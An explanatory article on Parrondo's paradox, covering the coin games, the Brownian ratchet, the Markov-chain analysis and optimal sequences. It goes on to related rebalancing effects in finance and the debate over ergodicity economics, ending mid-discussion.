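# Parrondo's paradox: how two losing games can combine into a winning one

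## The two games and where they came from

Parrondo's paradox is the result in probability theory that a player can lose money in the long run at each of two gambling games played alone, yet make money by switching between them. The Spanish physicist Juan Parrondo devised the standard example in 1996, using only weighted coins, as a simplified picture of a physical device that moves microscopic particles uphill. The result involves no contradiction, but Ethier and Lee (2009), in *Limit theorems for Parrondo's paradox*, defend the word "paradox" because it ordinarily requires only something surprising, as with Simpson's paradox or the St. Petersburg paradox.

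A simple example without probability shows how two losing games can combine into a winning one. In game one, the player loses 1 on every play. In game two, the player wins 3 if their capital is even and loses 5 if it is odd. Someone who starts with 100 and plays only game one is broke after 100 plays. Someone who plays only game two loses money at the same average rate, since their capital goes 100, 103, 98, 101, 96, a loss of 2 every two plays. But if the player alternates, beginning with game two, their capital goes 100, 103, 102, 105, 104. Game one always makes the capital even again before the next play of game two, so game two always wins 3. The player therefore gains 2 every two plays for as long as the opponent has money.

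Game one costs the player 1 each time, but it also changes the player's capital, which determines the payoff of game two, so the order of play matters a great deal. A player who alternates between the games, beginning with game one, goes from 100 to 99, 94, 93 and 88, losing 6 every two plays. Choosing between the games by coin toss also fails. Each play changes the capital by an odd amount, so the capital is even exactly half the time, and the average loss is 1 per play. Parrondo's own games are stranger, because a player can choose between them by coin toss and still win.

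### The rules

Each play in Parrondo's games has a stake of one unit, so the player's capital rises or falls by one. Game A uses a single coin, which wins with probability 1/2 − ε, where the bias ε (epsilon) is a small positive number that tilts the odds against the player. Game B uses two coins, and the player's capital determines which one to toss. If the capital is a multiple of three, the player tosses a bad coin, which wins with probability 1/10 − ε. Otherwise the player tosses a good coin, which wins with probability 3/4 − ε. Parrondo originally set ε at 1/200, or 0.005, according to *The tilted flashing Brownian ratchet* (Ethier and Lee, 2018). That gives the following odds.

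| Game | Capital before the play | Chance of winning 1 | Chance of losing 1 | Average gain on the play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | any | 0.495 | 0.505 | −0.01 |
| B | a multiple of three | 0.095 | 0.905 | −0.81 |
| B | not a multiple of three | 0.745 | 0.255 | +0.49 |

Zero, −3, −6 and so on count as multiples of three. Unlike in the toy case, play continues after the player runs out of money.

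Game A plainly loses. Game B also loses in the long run, even though the player tosses the good coin at two out of every three capital values. A newcomer with a random amount of money wins the first toss about 53 percent of the time, which Klarreich (2001), in *Playing Both Sides*, likens to a "new customer bonus". This advantage soon disappears because capital that is not a multiple of three tends to rise until it reaches one, where the bad coin loses about nine times in ten. The capital therefore spends much of its time moving between a multiple of three and the number just below. Over a long run, the player tosses the bad coin on about 38 percent of plays instead of 33 percent, which is enough to make game B a losing game.

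Parrondo chose the probabilities 1/10 and 3/4 so that game B would be fair without the bias. Starting from a multiple of three, the chance of three wins in a row is 1/10 × 3/4 × 3/4, or 0.05625, and the chance of three losses in a row is 9/10 × 1/4 × 1/4, which is also 0.05625. A bias of 0.005 lowers the chance of three straight wins to about 5.3 percent and raises the chance of three straight losses to about 5.9 percent. Many other pairs of coins would also make the unbiased game fair. Ethier and Lee (2017), in *The flashing Brownian ratchet and Parrondo's paradox*, give a formula for finding the good coin that balances any given bad coin.

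### What "losing" means

Game B's odds are very poor at some levels of capital and very good at others, so whether it is a losing game depends on its results over a long run of plays. Determining this requires three terms.

The *state* is whatever decides the odds of the next play. In game B it is the remainder when the capital is divided by three. A player with 7 units and a player with 100 units are in the same state, because both numbers leave a remainder of 1. Other versions use other states. In 2000 Parrondo published a variant with Gregory Harmer and Derek Abbott, two engineers at the University of Adelaide, in which the choice of coin depends on the player's last two results instead of the capital. Each result is a win or a loss, so this variant has four states.

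If someone plays game B for a very long time, the shares of plays that start at remainders 0, 1 and 2 settle to fixed values, whatever the starting capital. These long-run shares are called the *stationary distribution*, and the 38 percent above is one of them. A player who mixes in some plays of game A will visit the three remainders in different proportions.

The *rate of profit* is the average gain per play in the long run. It is the sum of the average gains in each state, each weighted by the share of plays spent there. Game A has the same odds in every state, so its rate is simply 0.495 − 0.505 = −0.01, and the player loses about one unit every hundred plays.

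Early work on the games was relaxed about what "fair" meant. Harmer and Abbott (1999), in *Parrondo's Paradox*, called a game fair if, over large distances, the capital was as likely to move up by a given amount as down by it. They conceded some doubt over whether game B without the bias was technically fair, because the starting capital affects the results of a short run. Ethier and Lee use a stricter definition, which they credit to Eric Key, Małgorzata Kłosek and Abbott. It concerns the player's cumulative profit when play goes on forever:

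- a game is *losing* if, with probability one, the cumulative profit tends to minus infinity;
- it is *winning* if, with probability one, the cumulative profit tends to plus infinity;
- it is *fair* if, with probability one, the cumulative profit swings without limit both ways, passing every level of loss and every level of gain.

These definitions do not depend on the starting capital. Ethier and Lee also proved that the cumulative profit divided by the number of plays converges to the rate of profit, so a game is losing if that rate is negative, winning if it is positive, and fair if it is zero. By this standard, games A and B are both fair when ε is zero and both losing when ε is positive. The same definitions apply to any fixed way of combining the games, and a combination shows the *Parrondo effect* if it wins although each game alone is losing or fair. The definitions describe only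 long-run results, and a player who follows a winning combination can easily be behind after a hundred plays.

### The flashing ratchet

Parrondo's coin games are adapted from a device in physics now called the flashing ratchet, which Armand Ajdari and Jacques Prost, two physicists in Paris, described in 1992. It uses Brownian motion, the constant jitter of a tiny particle in a fluid as the surrounding molecules hit it. A push to the left is as likely as a push to the right, so jitter alone doesn't move the particle anywhere on average. Ajdari and Prost found that an electric potential could turn the jitter into steady movement. Such a potential acts on charged particles as a landscape of hills and valleys acts on marbles. In the flashing ratchet, the landscape is shaped like the teeth of a saw, with a short, steep slope to the right of each valley and a long, gentle slope to the left.

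Parrondo and Dinís (2014) describe the cycle in *Brownian motion and gambling*. It begins with the sawtooth switched on and all the particles in one valley, at a temperature low enough that the jitter rarely carries them over a crest. When the sawtooth is switched off, the ground becomes flat and the particles spread out evenly in both directions. When it is switched back on, each particle slides into whichever valley lies beneath it. The nearer crest is on the right, so particles that wandered a short way right have passed it and drop into the next valley, while those that wandered just as far left have not reached the far crest and slide back to where they started. Repeating the cycle moves the particles as a group to the right.

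Ethier and Lee calculate the size of the effect for teeth four units long, with the near crest one unit to the right of the valley and the far crest three units to the left. By the end of the flat phase, about 26 percent of the particles have passed the near crest and under 3 percent have passed the far one. The particles keep jittering while the sawtooth is on, which changes these fractions slightly. With a strong sawtooth, 23.6 percent of the particles are one valley to the right after a full cycle and 3.3 percent are one valley to the left. The average particle has advanced by 0.68 units, about a sixth of a tooth. The flashes can come at regular or random times, but the flat phase has to last about as long as a particle needs to wander to the near crest. If it is much shorter, hardly any particles get there.

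Adding a small force to the left is like tilting the whole landscape. With the sawtooth off, the particles drift left. With it permanently on, they also drift left, though slowly, because they must jitter out of one valley after another. But if the sawtooth flashes on and off, they still move right, against the force, as long as the force is weak enough.

The second law of thermodynamics rules out drawing useful work from surroundings at a single uniform temperature. A toothed wheel with a spring-loaded catch, small enough for air molecules to turn, therefore can't wind up a weight, even though the catch seems to let it rotate in only one direction. Marian Smoluchowski explained in 1912 that the catch jitters too and keeps releasing the wheel, and Richard Feynman later made this explanation famous. The flashing ratchet can use random heat motion to move particles uphill without breaking the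 law because it has an outside supply of energy. Whenever the sawtooth comes on, it raises the energy of every particle on a slope, and whoever runs the switch has to provide that energy. Some of it goes into lifting the particles and the rest ends up as heat. Parrondo and Dinís note that the efficiency of such a motor falls far below the limit set by the second law.

### From particles to coins

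When the ratchet is turned into games, the particle's position becomes the player's capital, and time advances one play at a time. Free diffusion becomes game A, a coin toss that moves the capital up or down with nearly equal chances. The sawtooth becomes game B, which uses two coins. At every third value of the capital, the player tosses a bad coin, which pushes the capital down hard. At the two values in between, the player tosses a good coin, which pushes it up more gently. These coins correspond to the sawtooth's short steep slope and long gentle one. Switching between the games corresponds to flashing the sawtooth on and off, and the tilt becomes the bias ε. Without the bias, the effect is milder, since two fair games combine into a winning one.

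In 1999 this correspondence was still largely an analogy. Harmer and Abbott simulated game B from different starting amounts, recorded where the capital ended up, and used the results to sketch a landscape that would produce the same movement. They also found that the gain stops when the bias ε reaches about 0.012, just as a ratchet stops working when its tilt is too steep. Ethier and Lee later proved that, in the limit of ever smaller and faster steps, with the coins adjusted to match, the player's capital moves exactly like a particle in a tilted flashing ratchet.

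The correspondence does not extend to energy. Harmer and Abbott asked where the "energy" in the games comes from and left it as an open problem. When two people gamble against each other, there seems to be nothing left to solve, because the opponent pays for every unit the player wins and no law of physics requires the player to pay for switching between bets.

### From Turin to the newspapers

Parrondo presented the games in 1996 in a talk, "Efficiency of Brownian motors", at a workshop of a European research network on complexity and chaos, held at the Institute for Scientific Interchange Foundation in Turin. The games were meant to make the ratchet easy to explain. Its mathematics is difficult, and Parrondo told Klarreich of wanting to convey it "just with three simple numbers, such as 1/2, 3/4 and 1/10". Parrondo and Abbott worked through the details on napkins in a Madrid café, and Abbott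 took the games home to Adelaide, where Harmer joined in simulating them. Across 50,000 runs of 100 plays each, both games lost money when played alone. Repeatedly playing A twice and then B twice made money, and so did choosing between the games by coin toss.

Harmer and Abbott published the result twice in 1999, first at length in *Statistical Science* and then briefly in the 23/30 December issue of *Nature*. *Science News* covered it, the *New York Times* followed in January 2000, and people almost immediately suggested using the effect in biology, politics and the stock market. *Science News* overstated the result, reporting that the two games win in any sequence, and the abstract in *Statistical Science* nearly makes the same claim. Ethier and Lee showed that strict alternation (ABAB and so on) does not win.

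People have since applied the name to many other reversals that switching can cause. Pires, Pinto and colleagues (2026) review pairs of chaotic processes that become orderly when alternated, and orderly ones that become chaotic, in *Chaos and Parrondo's paradox*. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the effect in quantum versions of the random walk in *Quantum Parrondo's Paradox via a Single Phase Defect*.

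## Why switching between the games wins

If every game has fixed odds, switching between games only averages their results. Splitting plays evenly between a coin that loses an average of 0.01 units a play and one that loses 0.02 produces an average loss of 0.015 a play, whatever the order. This rule doesn't apply to Parrondo's games because game B's odds depend on the player's capital, which game A also changes. The effect is easiest to see by first setting the bias ε to zero, which makes both games fair, and then restoring it.

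### Game B on its own

Game B's three states are the remainders 0, 1 and 2. A win raises the remainder by one, except that 2 becomes 0. A loss lowers it by one, except that 0 becomes 2. The probabilities of these moves make up the game's *transition matrix*.

| Remainder before the play | Chance of moving to 0 | Chance of moving to 1 | Chance of moving to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (bad coin) | 0 | 1/10 | 9/10 |
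| 1 (good coin) | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 2 (good coin) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

Let π₀, π₁ and π₂ be the shares of the three remainders in the stationary distribution. They stay the same from one play to the next, so each column of the matrix gives an equation:

- π₀ = 1/4 π₁ + 3/4 π₂
- π₁ = 1/10 π₀ + 1/4 π₂
- π₂ = 9/10 π₀ + 3/4 π₁

The shares must also add up to 1, and the only solution is π₀ = 5/13, π₁ = 2/13 and π₂ = 6/13. The player therefore tosses the bad coin on 5/13 of plays, or 38.5 percent. The chance of winning a play is 5/13 × 1/10 + 8/13 × 3/4, which is exactly 1/2.

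The bad coin loses 0.8 units per toss on average and the good coin gains 0.5, so game B breaks even when the player tosses the bad coin on 5/13 of its plays. The player tosses the bad coin whenever the capital is a multiple of three, so game B becomes profitable if something else makes that happen on a smaller share of its plays.

### Mixing in game A at random

Game A moves the capital up or down with equal probability, so someone who played only game A would spend a third of their plays at each remainder of the capital when divided by 3. Mixing game A into game B therefore lowers π₀ from 5/13 towards 1/3. Parrondo and Dinís call this the "reorganisation of trends", because adding game A means that game B's good coin is played more often.

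Suppose the player tosses a fair coin before each play to choose the game. At a multiple of three, the chance of winning is halfway between 1/10 and 1/2, which is 3/10. Elsewhere it is halfway between 3/4 and 1/2, which is 5/8. Solving the matrix again with these numbers gives π₀ = 245/709, or 34.6 percent. The chance of winning a play is 245/709 × 3/10 + 464/709 × 5/8 = 727/1418, or about 51.3 percent. The rate of profit is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which is 18/709, or about 0.025 units a play. All of this profit comes from game B, which now gains an average of 0.051 units each time it is played, while game A breaks even.

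A formula that Luck (2019), in *Parrondo games as disordered systems*, uses gives the same answer without solving for the shares. Let p₀ be the chance of winning at a multiple of three and p₁ the chance of winning elsewhere, with q₀ and q₁ the matching chances of losing. Then

rate of profit = 3(p₀p₁² − q₀q₁²) / D, where D = 3 − p₀q₁ − q₀p₁ − p₁q₁.

D is always positive, so the game is a winning one if p₀p₁² is larger than q₀q₁². These products are the chances of three straight wins and three straight losses, respectively, starting from a multiple of three. In game A both are 12.5 percent, and in game B both are about 5.6 percent. With the averaged coins, three straight wins have a chance of 11.7 percent and three straight losses 9.8 percent. Averaging two balanced pairs of coins can give an unbalanced pair because each of these chances is a product of three probabilities.

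Ethier and Lee explain the same fact with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the bad coin's chance of winning and the vertical axis shows the good coin's, so every possible game is a point. The fair games form a curve, with winning games above it and losing games below. Mixing two games at random gives a point on the straight line between them. Between games A and B, the curve lies below this line, so every mixture of the two wins. For example, if the bad coin wins 30 percent of the time, the good coin must win about 60.4 percent of the time for the game to be fair. In the even mixture of A and B, the bad coin wins 30 percent of the time and the good coin wins 62.5 percent.

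The same holds for any fair game B whose bad coin wins less than half the time, as long as the player sometimes chooses game A, however rarely. If the coin for multiples of three wins more than half the time, the curve bends the other way, and two slightly winning games can combine into a losing one.

### Restoring the bias

With ε at 0.005, game A loses 0.01 units a play, and game B loses 0.0087 by Luck's formula. The even mixture's coins win with probabilities 0.295 and 0.62, and the mixture gains 0.0157 a play. Within it, game A still loses 0.01 a play on average, but game B gains 0.041. Scientific American's *A Mathematical Paradox Shows How Combining Losing Strategies Can Create a Win* at one point gives game B's loss on a one-dollar stake as 87 cents a play instead of 0.87 cents, and it gives the mixture's gain as 1.47 cents instead of 1.57.

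Over a short run, the average gain is small compared with the random variation in results. Ethier and Lee proved that the total profit over many plays follows a bell curve, and they calculated its standard deviation. After 100 plays of the random mixture, the average player is about 1.6 units ahead, but the standard deviation is about 9 units, so more than four in ten players are not ahead. After 10,000 plays, the average gain is about 157 units, the standard deviation is about 93, and roughly 95 percent of players are ahead.

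The gain falls almost linearly as the bias ε increases. The random mixture breaks even when ε is about 0.0131 and loses at larger values. Playing A twice and then B twice breaks even at a slightly smaller bias, about 0.0124, close to the limit of 0.012 that Harmer and Abbott found by simulation.

### The order of play

A player can also repeat a fixed pattern of games. The same method works if we multiply together one matrix for each play in the pattern, in order. The rates of profit below come from that calculation.

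| Way of playing | Rate of profit, ε = 0 | Rate of profit, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | −0.0100 |
| B only | 0 | −0.0087 |
| AB | 0 | −0.0067 |
| AAB | 0.0199 | 0.0092 |
| AABB | 0.0245 | 0.0147 |
| A or B by coin toss | 0.0254 | 0.0157 |
| ABB | 0.0679 | 0.0574 |
| ABABB | 0.0757 | 0.0652 |

ABB earns more than twice as much as choosing at random. Ethier and Lee helped explain why single plays of A work well by calculating the player's total gain from inserting plays of A into a very long run of game B without bias. One play of A raises the profit from the later plays of B by 0.142 units. Two in a row raise it by only half as much, because the second play often undoes the first one's move.

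Strict alternation, however, gains nothing. When a player repeats AB without bias, the capital before each play of A has remainder 0, 1 or 2 in 3/13, 1/13 and 9/13 of cases in the long run. Game A then moves the capital one step up or down with equal chances, so half the cases with remainder 1 or 2 become multiples of three. The capital is therefore a multiple of three before game B in 5/13 of cases, the same share as when B is played alone, and B breaks even. The shares for remainders 1 and 2 are 6/13 and 2/13 instead of 2/13 and 6/13, but this makes no difference because the player tosses the good coin at both.

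Without bias, alternating AB has an average gain of zero, so any bias makes it lose. Luck writes that the zero "comes as a surprise", since no obvious symmetry in the games requires it. Ethier and Lee proved that, without bias, every other pattern made of a block of As followed by a block of Bs wins.

Dinis (2014), in *The best sequence for Parrondo games*, proved that no fixed sequence beats ABABB in the long run. Earlier searches had found that ABABB was the best pattern of up to twelve plays, but they hadn't ruled out a better, longer one. Dinis considered infinitely many players who must all play the same game on each turn, and worked backwards from the last turn. With one turn left and no bias, the players should play B if fewer than 5/13 of them have capital that is a multiple of three, and A otherwise. That result gives the best choice with two turns left, then with three, and so on.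 When many turns remain, the best choices settle into the cycle ABABB, whatever capital the players started with.

The best sequence for a few plays can differ from the best one for long-run play. A player whose capital starts at a multiple of three and who has only four plays does best with ABAB, which gains 0.675 units on average when the bias is zero. This gain depends on the starting capital and does not keep growing if the player continues the pattern.

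### How large the effect can be

With Parrondo's original coins, the gains are a few hundredths of a unit per play. Ethier and Lee (2019), in *How strong can the Parrondo effect be?*, proved that with different parameters for the games, the rate of profit can get arbitrarily close to 1, the rate of a player who wins every play, even when both games must be fair when played alone.

Their construction replaces the three in game B's rule with a larger number, r, and makes the two coins more and more biased. In the limit, game B involves no chance. The player loses 1 whenever the capital is a multiple of r and wins 1 otherwise. If the player plays only game B, the capital rises to the next multiple of r and then alternates forever between that multiple and the number just below it. A single win at game A when the capital is at the multiple moves it past, and game B then raises it to the next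 one.

With r = 25, for example, the player alternates A and B five times and then plays B another 23 times, a pattern of 33 plays. Starting from a multiple of 25, the player finishes the pattern 25 units ahead unless all five plays of A lose, which has a probability of 1 in 32. In that case the player finishes 1 unit behind and wins it back over the next round of the pattern. The rate of profit is 0.71. With r = 3,125 and eleven alternations, it is 0.993. Ethier and Lee expect that random mixtures can also bring the rate arbitrarily close to 1, but they have not proved it.

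Such results require carefully chosen coins. Luck calculated how often the effect would appear if someone picked the winning probabilities of game A's coin and game B's two coins at random, then mixed the games evenly. Two losing games would combine into a winning one in only about 3 cases out of 10,000. Most games chosen this way are far from fair, and the small advantage from mixing cannot make up for their losses.

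### Odds that depend on past results

A rule about multiples of three suits a ratchet with evenly spaced teeth, but it is hard to imagine in biology or economics. So in *New paradoxical games based on Brownian ratchets*, Parrondo, Harmer and Abbott made the coin used in game B depend on the last two results instead, whether they came from game A or game B. Game A stays the same. Each winning probability below is again reduced by ε, and the shares are for ε = 0.

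| Last two results | Chance of winning at game B | Share of plays, B only | Share of plays, A or B by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| two losses | 9/10 | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| one win and one loss, in either order | 1/4 | 54.5% | 52.2% |
| two wins | 7/10 | 22.7% | 24.5% |

Without bias, the new game B is fair. After two losses, the chance of two straight wins is 9/10 × 1/4, or 22.5 percent. After two wins, the chance of two straight losses is 3/10 × 3/4, also 22.5 percent. Winning pairs are therefore as common as losing pairs. When the player chooses between A and B by coin toss, the first chance rises to 26.25 percent and the second only to 25 percent, so wins become more common than losses.

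The mechanism is the same as before. A player who plays only game B tosses its bad coin on 54.5 percent of plays, although a win and a loss would make up only half of all pairs of results if the results were random. Mixing in game A makes the results more random and lowers that share. Without bias, the mixture earns 5/429, or about 0.012, units a play. Strict alternation also wins here, at 1/44, or about 0.023, because nothing in this version cancels its effect.

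The random mixture stops winning at a smaller bias than the original one, when ε reaches 1/168, or about 0.006. But the effect depends less on exact numbers, because Parrondo and colleagues estimated that it appears across a range of possible coins about 50 times as large as in the original games. The odds can therefore depend on something other than capital, as long as playing the other game changes it.

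### Whether it is a paradox

Mathematicians objected to the name early on. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2000) wrote that the result was no more paradoxical than the fact that knocking before entering is better than entering before knocking. They explained the result by noting that multiplying matrices in a different order usually gives a different answer. Ethier and Lee consider this kind of explanation incomplete because it shows that combining the games can change the result, but not why the change should be a gain rather than a loss.

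Thomas Philips and Andrew Feldman made a more specific objection in a 2004 paper called *Parrondo's Paradox Is Not Paradoxical*. They pointed out that game B loses only with the mix of states it produces when played alone, and that combining the games changes this mix. With ε at 0.005, a player who sticks to game B has capital that is a multiple of three on 38.4 percent of plays, and loses an average of 0.0087 units per play. In the even mixture, the share falls to 34.5 percent, and each play of game B gains an average of 0.041 units. It is therefore a mistake to assume that game B also loses in the combination.

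Abbott answers such objections as Ethier and Lee do, by saying that a paradox only has to be "counterintuitive". The two sides disagree only about the word "paradox". Philips and Feldman explain the effect much as Abbott, Parrondo and Harmer did in 2000, when the three wrote that mixing the games makes the player toss the good coin more often.

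## Rebalancing between losing investments, and the link to ergodicity economics

In Parrondo's games the stake is always one unit, so wins and losses add up. An investor's gains and losses multiply, because whatever remains after one period is at risk in the next. As a result, someone who keeps rebalancing money between two investments that each lose value can make the total grow. This resembles Parrondo's paradox, and writers on finance often call it that, but it is a separate effect that works differently.

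### A shrinking stock with a growing average

Suppose a stock either doubles or falls to a third of its price in each period, with equal chances. Its *expected factor* is the probability-weighted average of the factors by which wealth can change in one period. Here it is (2 + 1/3)/2 = 7/6, an average gain of almost 17 percent. But over a long run the stock rises about as often as it falls, and one rise and one fall turn 1 unit of wealth into 2/3. Typical wealth is therefore multiplied by √(2/3), or about 0.82, each period. The *growth rate* is the average logarithm of the two factors. Here it is about −0.20, and a negative growth rate means that wealth shrinks in the long run.

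After 100 periods, the average over all possible outcomes is about 5 million times the starting amount, but the median investor has less than two billionths of what they started with. Only about one investor in a hundred has made money, and a few enormous fortunes account for the average.

Suppose the investor keeps only a quarter of their wealth in the stock and the rest in cash, which loses 0.5 percent a period to inflation. After each period the investor *rebalances*, selling some stock if it has risen and buying some if it has fallen, to bring it back to a quarter of the total. The table compares this with leaving the money alone, starting from 100 units.

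| Stock's first two moves | Rebalanced | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| up, up | 155.3 | 174.3 |
| up, down | 103.4 | 90.9 |
| down, up | 103.4 | 90.9 |
| down, down | 68.8 | 77.0 |
| Average of the four | 107.7 | 108.3 |

Rebalancing does better when the stock's rises and falls cancel out, and worse when the stock keeps moving in the same direction. Over many periods the rises and falls roughly balance, so wealth grows by about 3.4 percent every two periods, or 1.7 percent a period. After 100 periods the typical investor who rebalances has 5.3 times the starting amount. The typical investor who never rebalances has less than half the starting amount, because the stock is worth almost nothing and the cash has lost value.

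The stock comes from Maslov and Zhang's *Optimal Investment Strategy for Risky Assets*, which pairs it with cash that keeps its value. Wealth grows fastest, at about 2 percent a period, when a quarter of it is kept in the stock. Maslov and Zhang also simulated a stock that rises 30 percent or falls 24.4 percent each day. In one four-year run its price fell by a factor of 500, while an investor who kept 38 percent of their wealth in it made more than 500 times their starting capital.

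Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described an earlier version of the idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, using a stock that doubles or halves each period. The stock has a growth rate of zero, but an investor who keeps half their wealth in it and half in cash gains about 6 percent a period. David Luenberger used the same stock in the textbook *Investment Science* (1998), which helped spread the name *volatility pumping*.

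### Stutzer's stocks and bills

Michael Stutzer, a finance professor at the University of Colorado, applied the idea to more realistic investments in two papers, *The Paradox of Diversification* (2010) and *A Simple Parrondo Paradox* (2010). The calculation rests on a rule of thumb. A gain of 10 percent followed by a loss of 10 percent leaves 99 percent of the money, an average loss of half a percent per period. That is half of 0.1 squared, and in general

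growth rate ≈ mean return − variance / 2,

where the variance is the square of the volatility, the typical size of the swings around the mean.

Stutzer's stock has a mean return of 6 percent a year after inflation and a volatility of 40 percent. Its growth rate is roughly the mean return minus half the variance, which is 8 percent, so the stock loses about 2 percent a year. The other investment, Treasury bills (short-term government debt), loses 0.1 percent a year after inflation. Putting half the money in each cuts the mean return to about 3 percent, but it also halves the volatility, which cuts the variance to a quarter. Half the variance is then only 2 percent, so the portfolio grows.

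The blog post *Parrondo's Paradox in Finance* reproduces the calculation with a simplified stock that rises 46 percent or falls 34 percent each year. The results after 30 years, per unit invested, are as follows.

| Holding | Approximate growth rate | Median wealth | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | −2% | 0.57 | 5.74 |
| Bills | −0.1% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Half in each, rebalanced yearly | +0.95% | 1.34 | 2.39 |

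The rebalanced portfolio has a 57 percent chance of making money over the 30 years, compared with 43 percent for the stock alone. The portfolio would still grow by about 0.5 percent a year if the bills lost 1 percent a year. Its growth is more sensitive to the stock's mean return, which nobody knows in advance. If the stock's volatility and the return on bills stayed the same, the portfolio would shrink too at a mean stock return below about 4.1 percent, and the stock would grow on its own at one above 8 percent.

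### How this differs from Parrondo's games

Parrondo's games A and B each lose money for the average player. Stutzer's stock, however, has an expected return of 6 percent a year and loses only when measured by its compound growth rate or its median. In the University of Colorado at Boulder's *Rebalancing Investments Can Turn Losers Into Winners, CU Prof Says*, Stutzer describes investments that "on average would lose money on their own", which is true only if "average" refers to compound growth. Volatility pumping requires at least one investment with a positive expected return.

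A player in Parrondo's games also plays one game at a time, whereas the investor has to split their wealth between both investments in every period. Moving all of it back and forth does not help, because switching only averages the two negative growth rates. Someone who alternates between the doubling-or-third stock and the shrinking cash multiplies their wealth by about 0.82 in one period and 0.995 in the next, and so loses almost 10 percent a period.

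The stock's odds are the same in every period, regardless of the investor's capital or past choices, whereas game B's odds depend on the player's capital. The gain comes from the logarithm's curve, which flattens as wealth rises, so the logarithm of an average is higher than the average of the logarithms. With a quarter of the weight on the stock, the weighted average of the growth rates of the stock and the cash would be −0.054. The mixture's growth rate is +0.017 because the investor mixes the money before taking the logarithm.

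### Peters's coin

The physicist Ole Peters has based a critique of economics on a similar gamble. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The expected factor is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 percent per toss. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 0.9, so a single player's wealth shrinks by about 5 percent per toss in the long run. After 100 tosses, the crowd's average is about 130 times the starting amount, yet roughly 86 percent of players have lost money. The example opens *An Introduction to Ergodicity Economics*, a textbook that Peters and Alexander Adamou published in June 2025, according to the Santa Fe Institute.

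A quantity is *ergodic* if its average over time for one player equals its average over many players at one time. The growth of wealth in this gamble is not ergodic, because the crowd's wealth grows while the individual's shrinks. Ergodicity economics holds that people care about what happens to them over time. Peters and Adamou (2018) postulate in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* that individuals maximise the growth rate of their own wealth.

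They contrast this with expected utility theory, the standard account in economics. In that theory, each outcome has a subjective value, called its utility, and people choose the option with the highest average utility. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) accuses the theory of "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity".

The new approach has been applied to the St. Petersburg paradox, which is about a lottery. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, for a prize that starts at one dollar and doubles with each tail. The expected prize is infinite, but few people would pay more than about ten dollars to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people judge money by its utility, which rises with the logarithm of wealth. In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, Peters (2010) reaches a mathematically similar answer by calculating how a player's wealth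 would grow over time, without assuming anything about psychology. Peters argues that the average over many players matters only if they pool their winnings or if it matches what one player experiences over time.

Maximising the expected logarithm of wealth is right only when gains multiply. Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, recalls an example from John Kelly, who worked out the growth-maximising bet in 1956. A gambler gets an allowance of one dollar a week to bet on horses and never reinvests the winnings. Because the gains add instead of multiplying, the gambler should maximise the expected gain.

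Parrondo's player is in the same position, because the stake never grows. One player's profit per play settles at the rate of profit, and Ethier and Lee proved that the expected profit per play approaches the same number. Profit per play is therefore ergodic in the original games, so only the multiplicative version illustrates Peters's point.

### What economists reply

Economists had debated growth maximisation long before Peters. Paul Samuelson called it "arbitrary" as a general rule in 1971, and its link to the logarithm explains why. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories on a standard problem, how much of one's wealth to hold in a risky asset. For a widely used family of utility functions, expected utility theory gives

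share in the risky asset = (mean return − safe return) / (γ × variance),

where γ (gamma) measures how strongly the investor dislikes risk. Maximising growth gives the same formula with γ fixed at 1, the value for logarithmic utility. For Stutzer's stock and bills, that means holding about 38 percent in the stock. An investor with a γ of 2 would hold 19 percent, and the standard theory treats that as a matter of taste.

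Toda's harsher criticism is that ergodicity economics has produced few testable predictions. Toda describes someone who earns, spends and invests over three periods of life, and doubts that growth maximisation can determine what this person should do. But Toda accepts that the formula with γ equal to 1 is testable, so the argument doesn't fully support the word "pseudoscience".

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about ergodicity, because it applies even to a choice that one person makes once. They also offer a counterexample to growth maximisation, in which someone with 10,000 dollars must choose between two processes that last three rounds. The first cuts wealth to a thousandth in every round, leaving a tiny fraction of a cent. The second multiplies wealth by ten in each round, except for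 a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out practically everything. More than 99.9 percent of the time, it ends with 10 million dollars. The possible loss is so extreme that the first process has the higher growth rate, although virtually everyone would choose the second.

The example counts equally against logarithmic utility, which ranks the two processes the same way. Expected utility theory, however, allows people to have a different utility function. The example also shows that a growth rate can be a poor guide when there are only a few rounds. In one of Peters's simulations, the growth rate took about 75 time units to outweigh random variation. For Stutzer's half-and-half portfolio, expected growth takes more than 400 years to exceed one standard deviation of the random variation.

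Peters rejects the objection that growth maximisation is just logarithmic utility under another name, arguing that the logarithm follows from how wealth changes, not from anyone's taste. Wand, Kamps and Skjold (2024), in *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network*, apply growth maximisation to insurance. No fee benefits both the buyer and the seller if they look only at expected value, but such fees often exist if both look at growth rates. Logarithmic utility would give the same fees, so the disagreement is over why people behave this way. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to game theory, on the ground that a list of payoffs and their probabilities does not determine a player's utility function.

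If the same person faces both kinds of gamble, Peters's account predicts more caution when gains multiply than when they add up, whereas the other theory predicts that the person's utility function stays the same. David Meder and colleagues tested this by giving people about 150 dollars and 312 choices between gambles, once with additive changes and once with multiplicative ones. The participants were more cautious when gains multiplied.

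Doctor and colleagues dispute what this proves. Only ten randomly chosen rounds counted towards the payment, and the organisers kept the final payout between zero and about 560 dollars, so the changes were not fully multiplicative. The multiplicative gambles were also harder to work out, which could itself make people cautious.

### Expected wealth and trading costs

Chambers and Zdanowicz (2014), in *The Limitations of Diversification Return*, also object that rebalancing raises compound growth without raising expected wealth. They take two unrelated assets that each rise 25 percent or fall 20 percent in a year, and put half a dollar in each. After two years the expected value is 1.0506 dollars with or without rebalancing. The results differ in only four of the sixteen possible outcomes, with rebalancing about five cents ahead in two and five cents behind in the other two. Average compound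 growth is very slightly higher with rebalancing, an advantage they call a "mirage".

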